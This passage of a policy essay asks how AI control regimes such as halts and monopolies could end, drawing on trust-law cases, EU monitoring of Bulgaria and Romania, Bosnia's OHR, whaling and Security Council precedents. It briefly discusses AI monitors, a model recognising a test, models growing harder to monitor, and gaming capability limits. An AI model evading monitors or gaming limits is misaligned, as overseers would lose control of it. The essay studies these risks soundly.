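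The fund grew to about £600 million by 2022, but the debt was then £2,277.6 billion. The fund's share of the debt had risen from about 0.007 per cent to 0.026 per cent. At that compound rate of growth, the share would have taken almost six more centuries to reach 100 per cent.

Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* reports that the Attorney General applied to the court in 2018. By then the fund was 90 years old and Zedra was its third trustee. In 2020 the court found no practical possibility of meeting the condition, so it could apply cy-près.

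Zedra wanted to transfer the money to a new company that would support charities across the country, at its own discretion and for as long as it liked. The Attorney General proposed replacing the condition with a date in the next few days and using the money to reduce the debt. In *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022), a judge of the High Court of England and Wales chose the Attorney General's plan because it was closer to Farrer's intention. Zedra's lawyer called it "a futile, symbolic gesture", and he had a point, because the saving in interest would have paid for an extra £1.19 per primary school pupil per year. But the judge said it wasn't his job to find the best use for the money. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2023, according to Radcliffe Chambers' *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General [2023] EWCA Civ 1332*.

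Zedra was not trying to keep control, since it would have given up the fund under either plan. But left to itself, it would have replaced a condition that nobody could meet with a trust that had no condition for ending. The court could prevent that only because somebody brought the case, and nobody had done so for 90 years.

### An AI steward as a trustee

Suppose a coalition has a monopoly on the most advanced AI under a treaty whose stated purpose is to prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and researchers then solve alignment. If trust law applied, any beneficiary could ask a court to confirm that the monopoly had ended. The coalition could argue that it hadn't, but a judge would decide.

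She would begin with the treaty's wording, as the Massachusetts judges began with Jackson's will. Preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a purpose that people can achieve, at least in principle. But if the treaty spoke of protecting humanity from the dangers of AI, she could reason as those judges did and find the purpose unfulfilled for as long as AI existed. Drafters who want control to end should therefore state a narrow purpose and say that control lasts until a specific condition is met. That condition should be clearer than the one Jackson set for women's rights, because people would still argue today about whether his had been met.

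If the judge found that the purpose had been achieved, the coalition would have to wind up promptly. As a reasonable reserve, it might keep the staff and computers needed to protect the model weights during the handover, but not the best models for its own use. It would have to publish a plan with enough facts for people to object, and give them much longer than 30 days to do so. The treaty would also have to name the recipients, because sending the weights to everyone on Earth, the way a trustee pays beneficiaries, would arm criminals too.

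The comparison fails if no court can enforce its rulings against the steward. The four trustees in Boston said they would rather be removed than carry out the decree, but the court could rely on the state of Massachusetts to enforce it. A company acting as steward would face a similar court as long as the company remained weaker than its government, but a coalition of powerful states would not. Judges sometimes rule against their own governments, but a government with a monopoly on superintelligence might no longer need to obey them.

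Ending control by consent is also impossible, because the rule in Saunders v Vautier requires every beneficiary to agree, and here the beneficiaries include all the world's children and people not yet born. Governments are the obvious representatives, but those in the coalition would be profiting from the monopoly, so under the American code their consent to anything that prolonged it would be suspect. A court also couldn't do much for people who objected to ending control. In an ordinary trust, it can buy them an annuity or keep part of the trust going for them. But an annuity wouldn't compensate someone who thinks that ending a halt will kill everyone, and nobody can keep the halt going just for her.

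The founders may also differ. Claflin's father was dead, and he was disposing of his own money. An AI steward may have written the treaty itself, and its powers would restrict what other people do with their own property. If a court protected the founder's purpose in that case, it would be protecting the steward from its beneficiaries.

The worry behind the Claflin decision still applies, however. The court thought Adelbert might waste his inheritance if he got it early, and people impatient for AI's benefits might likewise end control too soon. A treaty could guard against that without letting the steward decide what the treaty means, by requiring the judge to read any doubtful wording against the steward. The Kansas Judicial Council records a similar precaution for family trusts. The state's drafting committee proposed to cancel most gifts to a person who wrote the trust document for the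 founder, unless the founder knew what it contained and had independent legal advice.

### Limits on the dead hand

Private trusts also face limits that apply whether or not their purpose has been achieved. The best known is the rule against perpetuities. In its traditional form, it cancels a gift from the start if the gift could take effect more than 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when it was made. A gift to someone's descendants "when alignment is solved" would fail, because nobody can be certain that alignment will be solved in time. Many American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule.

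Newman (2005), in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the UTC*, treats this rule and the Claflin doctrine as two parts of an old argument about how far founders should control the future. He quotes the view that society must limit the power of the dead over human affairs. The Uniform Trust Code is stricter with private trusts that serve a purpose and have no identifiable beneficiaries. Most are enforceable for at most 21 years, although states may choose a different period.

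Charitable trusts are exempt from the limits on how long a trust can last. The public tolerates this partly because an attorney general can take a charity to court and a judge can replace its trustees. An AI steward would very likely claim the same exemption because it works for all of humanity, but its claim would be much weaker if nobody could take it to court.

Twenty-one years might be a reasonable outer limit for a monopoly. For a halt, it would be safer to require a new decision by the people then alive, who might well choose to continue it. Either limit would have to be one the steward could not change. Farrer's National Fund could grow for 90 years because Parliament passed a special Act in 1927 exempting such funds from the usual limits. A government acting as steward could pass a similar Act for itself.

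## Conditions met in stages: EU monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania, and capability thresholds for AI

A steward could give up control in stages, loosening its oversight as others meet a list of benchmarks, whereas a judge usually decides only whether a trust has ended. A mistake at one stage does less harm than a mistake in giving up all control at once, and people can see how one step went before they take the next. The European Union tried something like this for almost 17 years with two of its members, Bulgaria and Romania.

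### Ten benchmarks for two countries

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007 with weak courts and a lot of corruption. *Commission Formally Closes Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (Wahl, 2023) describes the fear that these weaknesses would keep them from applying EU law effectively. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had therefore set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism in December 2006. Its two founding decisions contained four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria.

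| Subject | Romania | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | More transparent and efficient justice, with a stronger council overseeing judges and prosecutors | Constitutional amendments on judicial independence; new laws on the courts and civil procedure; continued reform of the judiciary |
| High-level corruption | An agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest; continued non-partisan investigations | Non-partisan investigations, with reports on them |
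| Other corruption | Further measures, especially in local government | Further measures, especially at the borders and in local government |
| Organised crime | None | A strategy against it, including confiscation of criminals' assets |

Some of Romania's benchmarks, such as continuing to investigate corruption, had no end point, unlike setting up an agency, so somebody had to decide how much was enough to meet them.

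The European Commission decided when to end its monitoring of Bulgaria and Romania. Its *Rule of Law* announcement confirms that monitoring would end when the countries had satisfactorily met all the benchmarks. According to its *Q&A*, the Commission had to inform the Council, where the member governments meet, and take account of any observations, but it didn't need the Council's approval. If the Commission did nothing, monitoring continued.

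The Commission gained much less from delay than the foreign powers in China did, so the mechanism is useful for studying what goes wrong when the certifier has little desire to prolong its role.

### How the list grew

The Commission reported on each country every six months at first, and later about once a year. In January 2017, after ten years of monitoring, it gave Romania 12 recommendations and Bulgaria 17, and said that carrying them out would be enough to close the mechanism unless a country clearly reversed its progress.

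Within a week, Romania's government issued an emergency decree that would have decriminalised some abuses of office. It withdrew the decree after mass protests. But in 2018 it removed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, and Parliament changed the laws on judges and prosecutors. That November the Commission said the 12 recommendations were no longer enough and added eight more, including one to suspend the new justice laws. It also provisionally closed three of Bulgaria's six benchmarks that month.

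The Commission had reserved the right to respond to a reversal, and it could point to particular things Romania had done since the list came out. Such actions are a much better reason for adding a condition than a new worry about an old situation, although the government concerned might reasonably object that the requirements had changed.

Longer lists also have a drawback when everyone is honest. Suppose a country has carried out every recommendation, but the inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding any given one unmet, independently of the others. With 12 recommendations, the country has a 54 per cent chance of passing them all (0.95^12). With 20, the chance is 36 per cent. Each added recommendation makes monitoring less likely to end too early but more likely to go on too long.

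In May 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by Romanian judges and prosecutors to some of the justice laws. It held that the benchmarks bound Romania until the Commission repealed the 2006 decision. Romania also had to take due account of the Commission's recommendations and avoid measures that could jeopardise the benchmarks. The later lists of recommendations therefore had legal weight, but less than the four original benchmarks. The ruling didn't settle the matter inside Romania, where the Constitutional Court held weeks later that ordinary judges still couldn't set aside national laws it had found constitutional.

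### Release, and what followed

The European Commission found in October 2019 that Bulgaria had met the obligations it took on at accession, and reached the same conclusion about Romania in November 2022. In both cases it listed further commitments the country had to carry out. It considered this work complete in June 2023. In *Closing of the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria and Romania* (2023), the Commission asked the Council for any observations by 25 August, and it formally closed the mechanism on 15 September.

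For almost four years, therefore, the Commission no longer reported on Bulgaria but hadn't released it from the mechanism either. This mattered for Bulgaria's entry to Schengen, the area in which Europeans cross borders without checks. The EU had concluded in 2011 that both countries met Schengen's own technical requirements, but every member could veto their entry. BNT's *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2023) reports that the Netherlands gave the mechanism as one of its reasons for blocking Bulgaria.

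The link gave the mechanism some force it otherwise lacked. The Commission never used its strongest sanction, which was to let other members stop recognising the two countries' court judgments. But meeting the benchmarks didn't guarantee entry to Schengen. Austria blocked both countries in December 2022 over migration, about two weeks after the favourable finding on Romania, and neither joined fully until January 2025.

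The evidence on whether the reforms worked is mixed. The political scientists Corina Lacatus and Ulrich Sedelmeier concluded in 2020 that monitoring had done more in Romania than in Bulgaria, even though the EU threatened no credible penalty in either country. They attributed the difference to Romania's stronger anti-corruption institutions and public support for them. In 2015 Romania's anti-corruption prosecutors sent more than 1,200 people to trial, including the sitting prime minister, whom a court later acquitted.

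The events of 2017 and 2018 showed how quickly a new majority could attack those institutions, even while the EU was still monitoring. In Bulgaria, less than nine months after the favourable finding, crowds were demanding that the prime minister and the chief prosecutor resign over corruption. In October 2020 the European Parliament passed a resolution criticising the state of the rule of law there. The Commission had not necessarily been wrong in 2019, since it was judging whether Bulgaria had met its promises of 2006, not whether it was well governed. Still, most people would expect a finding on those promises to give some indication of how well the country was governed.

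Transparency International's index of perceived corruption runs from 0 (very corrupt) to 100 (very clean). Between 2012 and 2023 Romania's score rose from 44 to 46 and Bulgaria's from 41 to 45. Perceptions can miss real reforms, and putting more politicians on trial may even make a country look worse. Still, these small gains are little evidence that the ten benchmarks transformed the two countries.

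The Commission still oversees both countries after the end of special monitoring, through the annual rule of law report it publishes on every member. I think this is a strength of the design, because a country can leave special monitoring without anyone having to certify that it will never need watching again.

### Bosnia exchanges a date for conditions

The 1995 Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina and created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. *Bonn Voyage* (Pepić, 2025) describes the original mandate, to facilitate and interpret the agreement, as soft. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international bodies, accepted that the High Representative could also impose laws and dismiss officials, which is far more power than the Commission had over Romania.

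OHR's *High Representative's statement following the meeting of the Peace Implementation Council* announced in 2006 that the Council had set a date for closing the Office of the High Representative (OHR), 30 June 2007, subject to a final review. The review led to a year's delay, and in February 2008 the Council replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions. Microsoft and OpenAI later made the opposite change, replacing a condition with dates.

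OHR's own account of the agenda lists the objectives:

- a settlement of who owns state property
- a settlement for military property
- completion of the arbitration award on the disputed district of Brčko
- fiscal sustainability
- entrenchment of the rule of law

The two conditions were that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the EU and that the Council's Steering Board assess the situation positively, based on full compliance with the Dayton Agreement.

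Some of these requirements are much easier to meet than others. Bosnia signed the EU agreement within four months. It could demonstrate the rule of law by adopting two strategies and passing a law on aliens and asylum, even if its judges were corrupt. But the positive assessment covers almost anything, so the Steering Board could keep the Office open after Bosnia had met every other requirement.

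The property objectives posed a different difficulty because Bosnian politicians had to agree on them. Those who wanted the Office to stay could refuse to settle, and the Bosnian Serb leaders who most wanted it gone had to accept a division of property they opposed to get it closed. OHR blamed the gridlock on chronic disagreement among the main parties. At the 25th anniversary of the Dayton agreement in 2020, the Peace Implementation Council was still insisting on the full agenda.

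By late 2026 the Office was open but had no permanent head. Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, left in the summer. Oslobođenje's *Novi visoki predstavnik nije izabran, evo ko će vršiti dužnost umjesto Schmidta* (2026) reports that his first deputy took over temporarily because the Council's ambassadors couldn't agree on a successor. They missed their own deadline of 14 July. Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* reports that France, Germany and Britain wanted to keep the Office's full powers.

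There was still no agreement in October. Šajinović (2026), in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći*, attributes the deadlock to differences between Washington and European governments, and warns that no new High Representative will have real power without their joint support. Control may be fading in Bosnia even though no one has found that it achieved its purpose. Later that month, Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reported a proposal by Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, for one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. The proposal would again set a date for ending control, after 18 years in which ending it depended on conditions.

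### OpenAI's thresholds

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a staged approach to superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI developers would agree to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

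Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right for the moment. But the post includes a sensible default, under which a limit would stay in place until somebody showed that it was safe to go further. OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure capability.

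The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

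Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to emerge between scores of about 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's test text, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

### Problems with the measure

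Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, so that −ln p adds up to 700 for each. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters would remove most of this effect, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment was easy. He agrees, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs adjusting.

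A problem that is harder to fix is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training, which taught the models to reason through problems. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it could have blocked GPT-4.5, which was mainly a larger model, while allowing the far more capable GPT-5.2.

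A developer might also game the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game. Both agree that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

AI developers may also cross thresholds faster than a certifier can assess them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would take 11 months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but less than seven weeks at the new one. The Commission took six months to write its next report on Romania. Toby Ord suspects that the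 shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text. But if the trend is real, a certifier would have to use widely spaced thresholds or be able to pause development while it worked.

### Applying the earlier lessons

Even if perplexity worked perfectly, it would show only how close a developer was to a limit, not whether the developer had earned the right to go past it. Nearly all the trouble in Brussels and Sarajevo was with the second kind of judgement, and OpenAI has so far offered no measure for it.

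"The development of a successor" to today's monitors could become an empty milestone, like the strategies that Bosnia had to adopt, because somebody could develop a successor that hardly works. A better milestone would be a result, such as catching a stated share of the sabotage that outside testers had secretly told a model to attempt. The share could stay fixed while the testers invented new kinds of sabotage, so developers would know in advance which additions to expect.

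The Commission could close half of Bulgaria's benchmarks because progress against organised crime is worth having even if the courts are still slow. AI safeguards depend on each other much more than those benchmarks do. A monitor is of little use if the model can switch it off, or if thieves can copy the weights and run the model without it. I don't think a developer should get partial credit for having most of the safeguards when the missing one protects the rest.

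Backsliding is a worse problem for AI than it was for Romania, because it can happen without a change of government. AISI's tests already suggest that models become harder to monitor as they improve, and Pachocki expects more of this in the range where he thinks new capabilities will appear. A developer could honestly pass the monitoring test, train a stronger model as permitted, and find that the result no longer held. Limits that evolve should therefore be able to tighten. The agreement should state this at the start, as the Commission did in 2017, and should require developers to stop using models they can no longer monitor. Such a rule can't be fully effective, because a stolen or published model can't be recalled.

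Concerns unrelated to the conditions will probably be hard to keep out of decisions about AI too. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind, and says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If one large developer stayed outside the agreement, the rest would press for looser limits whatever the state of their safeguards. A government that wanted a stronger model for its armed forces might do the same, just as the Netherlands and Austria brought their own concerns to the Schengen vote.

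Letting developers judge themselves is especially risky because most would gain from passing a threshold early, whereas the stewards in China gained from delay. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. Three days after the release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on at full speed for much longer. OpenAI may have had adequate safeguards by the release, but it made that judgment itself while it had a commercial interest in selling the model.

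Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should set the bounds democratically, but admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to design the mechanism. The EU has a small part of such a mechanism. Under its code of practice, developers' reports on monitorability go to the AI Office in Brussels, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). An office that receives such reports could learn to judge them, but it would also need the power to keep a limit in place when it found them unconvincing.

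## Who could certify instead of the steward

If people can't rely on a steward to report its own success, someone else has to judge whether it has succeeded. The main candidates are expert panels, courts, the governments that signed the treaty, and the public, through a direct vote. A good certifier understands the evidence, has little to gain from either answer, reaches findings that people accept, and can make the steward obey, but every candidate falls short on at least one of these counts.

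| Certifier | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | High, if the steward shares its evidence | Mixed, because many experts have worked for AI companies or campaigned against them | Weak among people who distrust experts | None of its own |
| Court | Low, though it can hear experts from both sides | High, unless the steward appoints the judges | High where people respect the courts | Good against a company, poor against a powerful state |
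| Member governments | Fairly high for those with their own AI testers and intelligence services | Low | Good among their own citizens, poor elsewhere | High |
| Public vote | Low | High, unless the steward controls what voters hear | High if everyone affected can vote | None without a government to carry out the result |

An expert panel is the natural choice for certifying a technical condition. WHO used one for smallpox, and Microsoft and OpenAI planned one for AGI. But Finke gives several reasons why governments might reject the findings of an expert council on AI. Governments might worry more than the council about mass unemployment and less about rogue AI, or they might be more or less cautious than the council. They would also see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty, which could discourage them from signing.

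Part of this disagreement is about values, and experts have no special authority over those. A panel can estimate that an alignment method is 93 per cent likely to work, but whether that is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A treaty could therefore set the required probability in advance and have the panel report its estimate.

A court has to decide even when the evidence is balanced, and it has to give reasons. But judges have to wait for somebody to sue, which took 90 years in the case of Britain's National Fund. They also struggle to make a great power comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

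Governments can enforce their findings, but they have the most at stake. A government whose companies have fallen behind might want a halt to last until they catch up, and one with a share in a monopoly might never want the monopoly to end. A public vote can establish what people want, but not whether an alignment method works.

### Who certifies the certifier?

Whoever appoints the certifier may have an interest in what it decides. A second body could check the appointments, but somebody would have to appoint that body too. If every certifier needs the approval of another trustworthy certifier, the first one can never be approved.

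In practice the certifier only has to be less biased than the steward. A former head of WHO's smallpox unit sat on the commission that certified eradication, and the commission's judgment was still more credible than the campaign's own. People can also divide the work, so that one body gathers the evidence, another judges it and a third orders the steward to stop. Each body will have interests, but they need not all have the same ones.

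Dividing the work among several bodies protects much better against control ending too early than against it lasting too long. Suppose a steward has a 20 per cent chance of capturing any one body, independently of the rest. If a single body did all the work, the steward would have a 20 per cent chance of getting the answer it wanted. If three bodies must all agree before control ends, a steward that wants to leave too early has to capture all three, and its chance of doing so is 0.8 per cent (0.2^3). A steward that wants to stay too long needs only one of them to stall, and its chance is about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8^3). Dividing the work is therefore good protection for a halt, where the main fear is that control will end too early. For a monopoly, it could make matters worse unless a body that misses its deadline counts as having approved.

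Certifiers may also have their own reasons for delay. An inspectorate with two thousand staff and no other work would close itself down by reporting that the danger had passed. Paying the staff for a fixed term whatever they found would reduce their incentive to delay. It wouldn't remove all bias, since anyone who knows enough about AI to judge it has probably spent years forming opinions about it.

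### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence relies on both experts and the public. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists think developers can proceed safely and the public is firmly in favour. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, had already polled Americans about superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence".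 That doesn't follow, because people can dislike unregulated development, or have no opinion about it, and still want superintelligence soon. So whoever words a poll's questions and announces its results has some of a certifier's power.

The poll also suggests that the two conditions are connected. Many of the 64 per cent might support superintelligence once scientists agreed, but scientists and the public can disagree widely for a long time. In a 2015 Pew survey, 88 per cent of a large American scientific association's members thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.

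The signatories may not agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists can never honestly reach the consensus the statement requires.

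In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but he worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he didn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. He also expected any real version of the policy to need a global body with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz replies that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things. That is sensible, but somebody would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

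One of his readers asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, and suspected that the statement would stop AI more or less forever. Most technologies never had to meet them, so their history proves little. Commercial whaling is a better test, because governments stopped it and promised to reconsider once scientists had reported.

### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, in which member governments set catch limits, voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review, based on the best scientific advice. It would assess the decision's effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other limits.

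The Commission's scientists had assessed only some stocks by 1990, and the ban stayed. Meanwhile they were developing a procedure for setting safe catches. It uses past catches and estimates of current numbers, allows less hunting when the estimates are uncertain, and allows none from a stock below 54 per cent of its original size. The scientists tested it on whale populations simulated over a century, including cases where surveys had overcounted the whales or whalers had hidden some of their catch. They recommended it unanimously. When the Commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned.

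The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but kept all commercial catches at zero until members could agree on a wider scheme that included inspection. Talks on that scheme had broken down by 2006, and the ban is still in place.

The whaling countries considered this a breach of faith. The 1982 decision had referred to scientific advice, the scientists had given theirs, and some stocks, such as certain minke whales, were large enough to hunt. They also pointed out that the founding convention was meant to make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. Norway had formally objected to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

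Their opponents had a good argument about enforcement, because a safe catch limit is no use if whalers ignore it. At about the time the Commission was considering the procedure, Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had hidden the killing of roughly 180,000 whales in earlier decades. But some governments had a different reason. Australia, for example, wants a permanent ban because it objects to killing whales at all, so no estimate of minke whale numbers could change its position.

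The voting rules let the two groups of opponents jointly keep the ban in place. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so just over a quarter can keep it at zero. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, but the declaration had no legal effect.

A consensus on AI alignment could lead to a similar argument. Researchers might agree that a method works without settling whether developers would use it or whether people want superintelligence at all. The Statement on Superintelligence improves on the whaling decision by making public support an explicit condition, so nobody could fairly complain if scientific agreement alone didn't lift the prohibition. But the coalition behind it, like the one behind the whaling ban, includes people who want to wait and people who probably want to stop for good, and the two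 groups can work together until the scientists report.

The comparison is limited because most countries gave up nothing when they stopped whaling, so they could keep the ban for moral reasons. A halt on superintelligence might mean going without new medicines and economic growth, so the pressure to end it would be much greater.

### Five certifiers

A treaty could have several certifiers vote. Suppose there are five, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of approving if the condition is met and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If all five must approve, control ends only 33 per cent of the time when the condition is met (0.8^5). If three approvals are enough, control ends 94 per cent of the time when the condition is met and less than 1 per cent of the time when it isn't.

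The last two columns of the table add a 20 per cent chance that all five rely on the same flawed evidence and so vote the same way.

| Votes needed | Approval if met | Approval if not met | Approval if met, with shared error | Approval if not met, with shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% | 91% | 2.7% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.05% | 75% | 2.0% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | 42% | 2.0% |

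If the condition has an even chance of being met, requiring all five votes is better than requiring three only when ending control too early would be more than about 72 times as bad as waiting needlessly for the next vote. People who fear extinction would put the ratio far above 72, so on these figures they should prefer unanimity.

Shared error removes most of the benefit of having several certifiers. If all five have the same weakness, the chance that they all give a false approval rises from one in 100,000 to one in 50, and adding another fifty certifiers with that weakness would hardly reduce it. People who certify AI could easily share errors, because they might have trained at the same few companies or all read the results of the same test, which the model had recognised as a test. Choosing people who use different methods and get their evidence separately would help more than appointing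 a larger panel.

Requiring unanimity also lets a steward block approval by capturing a single certifier. If one of the five always votes no, approval can never be unanimous, but at least three of the other four would still approve a met condition 82 per cent of the time.

Repeated votes create a risk in the other direction, because a single approval is enough to end control. If the condition stays unmet and five certifiers vote afresh every year, the three-vote rule has an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one false approval in ten years. Requiring approval two years running would cut this to less than 0.1 per cent, if one year's errors didn't carry over to the next.

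### The reverse veto

So far, control has continued whenever the certifiers failed to approve its end. The UN Security Council usually works this way. It needs nine of its fifteen votes to act, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision. If a measure has no end date, ending it takes another decision, which any permanent member can also block. In 1993 the international lawyer David Caron called this the reverse veto. It lets one permanent member keep sanctions in force after all the other members have changed their minds, even though it couldn't have imposed them alone.

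Iraq is the main example. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council decided that it would end its ban on Iraqi exports only once it agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, notes that the United States' reverse veto prevented the Council from easing the sanctions. They lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

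Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and obstructed their work, so other governments had good reason to doubt it. But in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, so at least one permanent member of the Security Council was adding its own condition.

Caron suggested that the Council write a different voting rule into its resolutions, so that a large majority could end them and no single member could block this. Galbraith favours clauses that let somebody outside the Council end a measure. Such a clause specifies who can act, what standard they must apply and how long the measure then takes to end. In 1995, for example, the Council decided that its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would end in stages after the UN secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia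 had signed the Dayton agreement.

The Council did something similar in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, under which its earlier sanctions resolutions would end when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had taken certain steps, such as removing centrifuges and shipping out enriched uranium. The agency reported this in January 2016, and the earlier resolutions ended the same day. This is some of the best evidence that an outside certifier can end control on time. But an agency that had to report on whether alignment was solved would have a far harder job than counting centrifuges, and governments would find its report much easier to dispute.

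Galbraith argues that such a clause needs protection against arbitrary use, through a trustworthy body, a strict standard or a balance of the two. She also warns that people may rush to finish what they are doing during the notice period. A steward with sixty days of monopoly left could spend them training the largest model its data centres can handle.

### Draft treaties with no end date

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty would ban superintelligence and have unlimited duration. Its preamble refers to the danger "under present conditions", but no article describes what would happen if conditions changed. All the parties would have to accept an amendment, so any one government could block an amendment to lift the ban.

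The limits on training are much easier to change. A 15-member council, with the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected ones, could raise or lower them by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, or fewer if some members abstained. But the director-general of the treaty's agency would have to propose the change, and might not want to propose one that left the agency with less to do.

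Six governments could thus permit training runs a thousand times larger, but they couldn't permit anyone to build superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whether or not it would do so. An aligned system could meet that definition, so solving alignment would not end the ban. Governments that wanted to end the ban might raise the limits until it had little effect, although the draft requires a full amendment for fundamental changes to an article's purpose.

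This combination has some merit. Small mistakes in the limits are probably reversible, and the council can correct them quickly. People might never be able to reverse a decision to let anyone build superintelligence, so it makes sense to require much wider agreement for it. But a single government that profited from the ban, or wanted concessions on something else, could block that decision forever. Requiring a very large majority, with no veto for anyone, would be nearly as cautious.

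Scher and colleagues' version of the treaty gives the decision to far fewer governments. The council would start with only the United States and China, and its members could amend the treaty by consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them. The researchers favor requiring consensus because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. The requirement would also let either of the two countries keep the halt in force, and the other signatories could not end it even if they all agreed.

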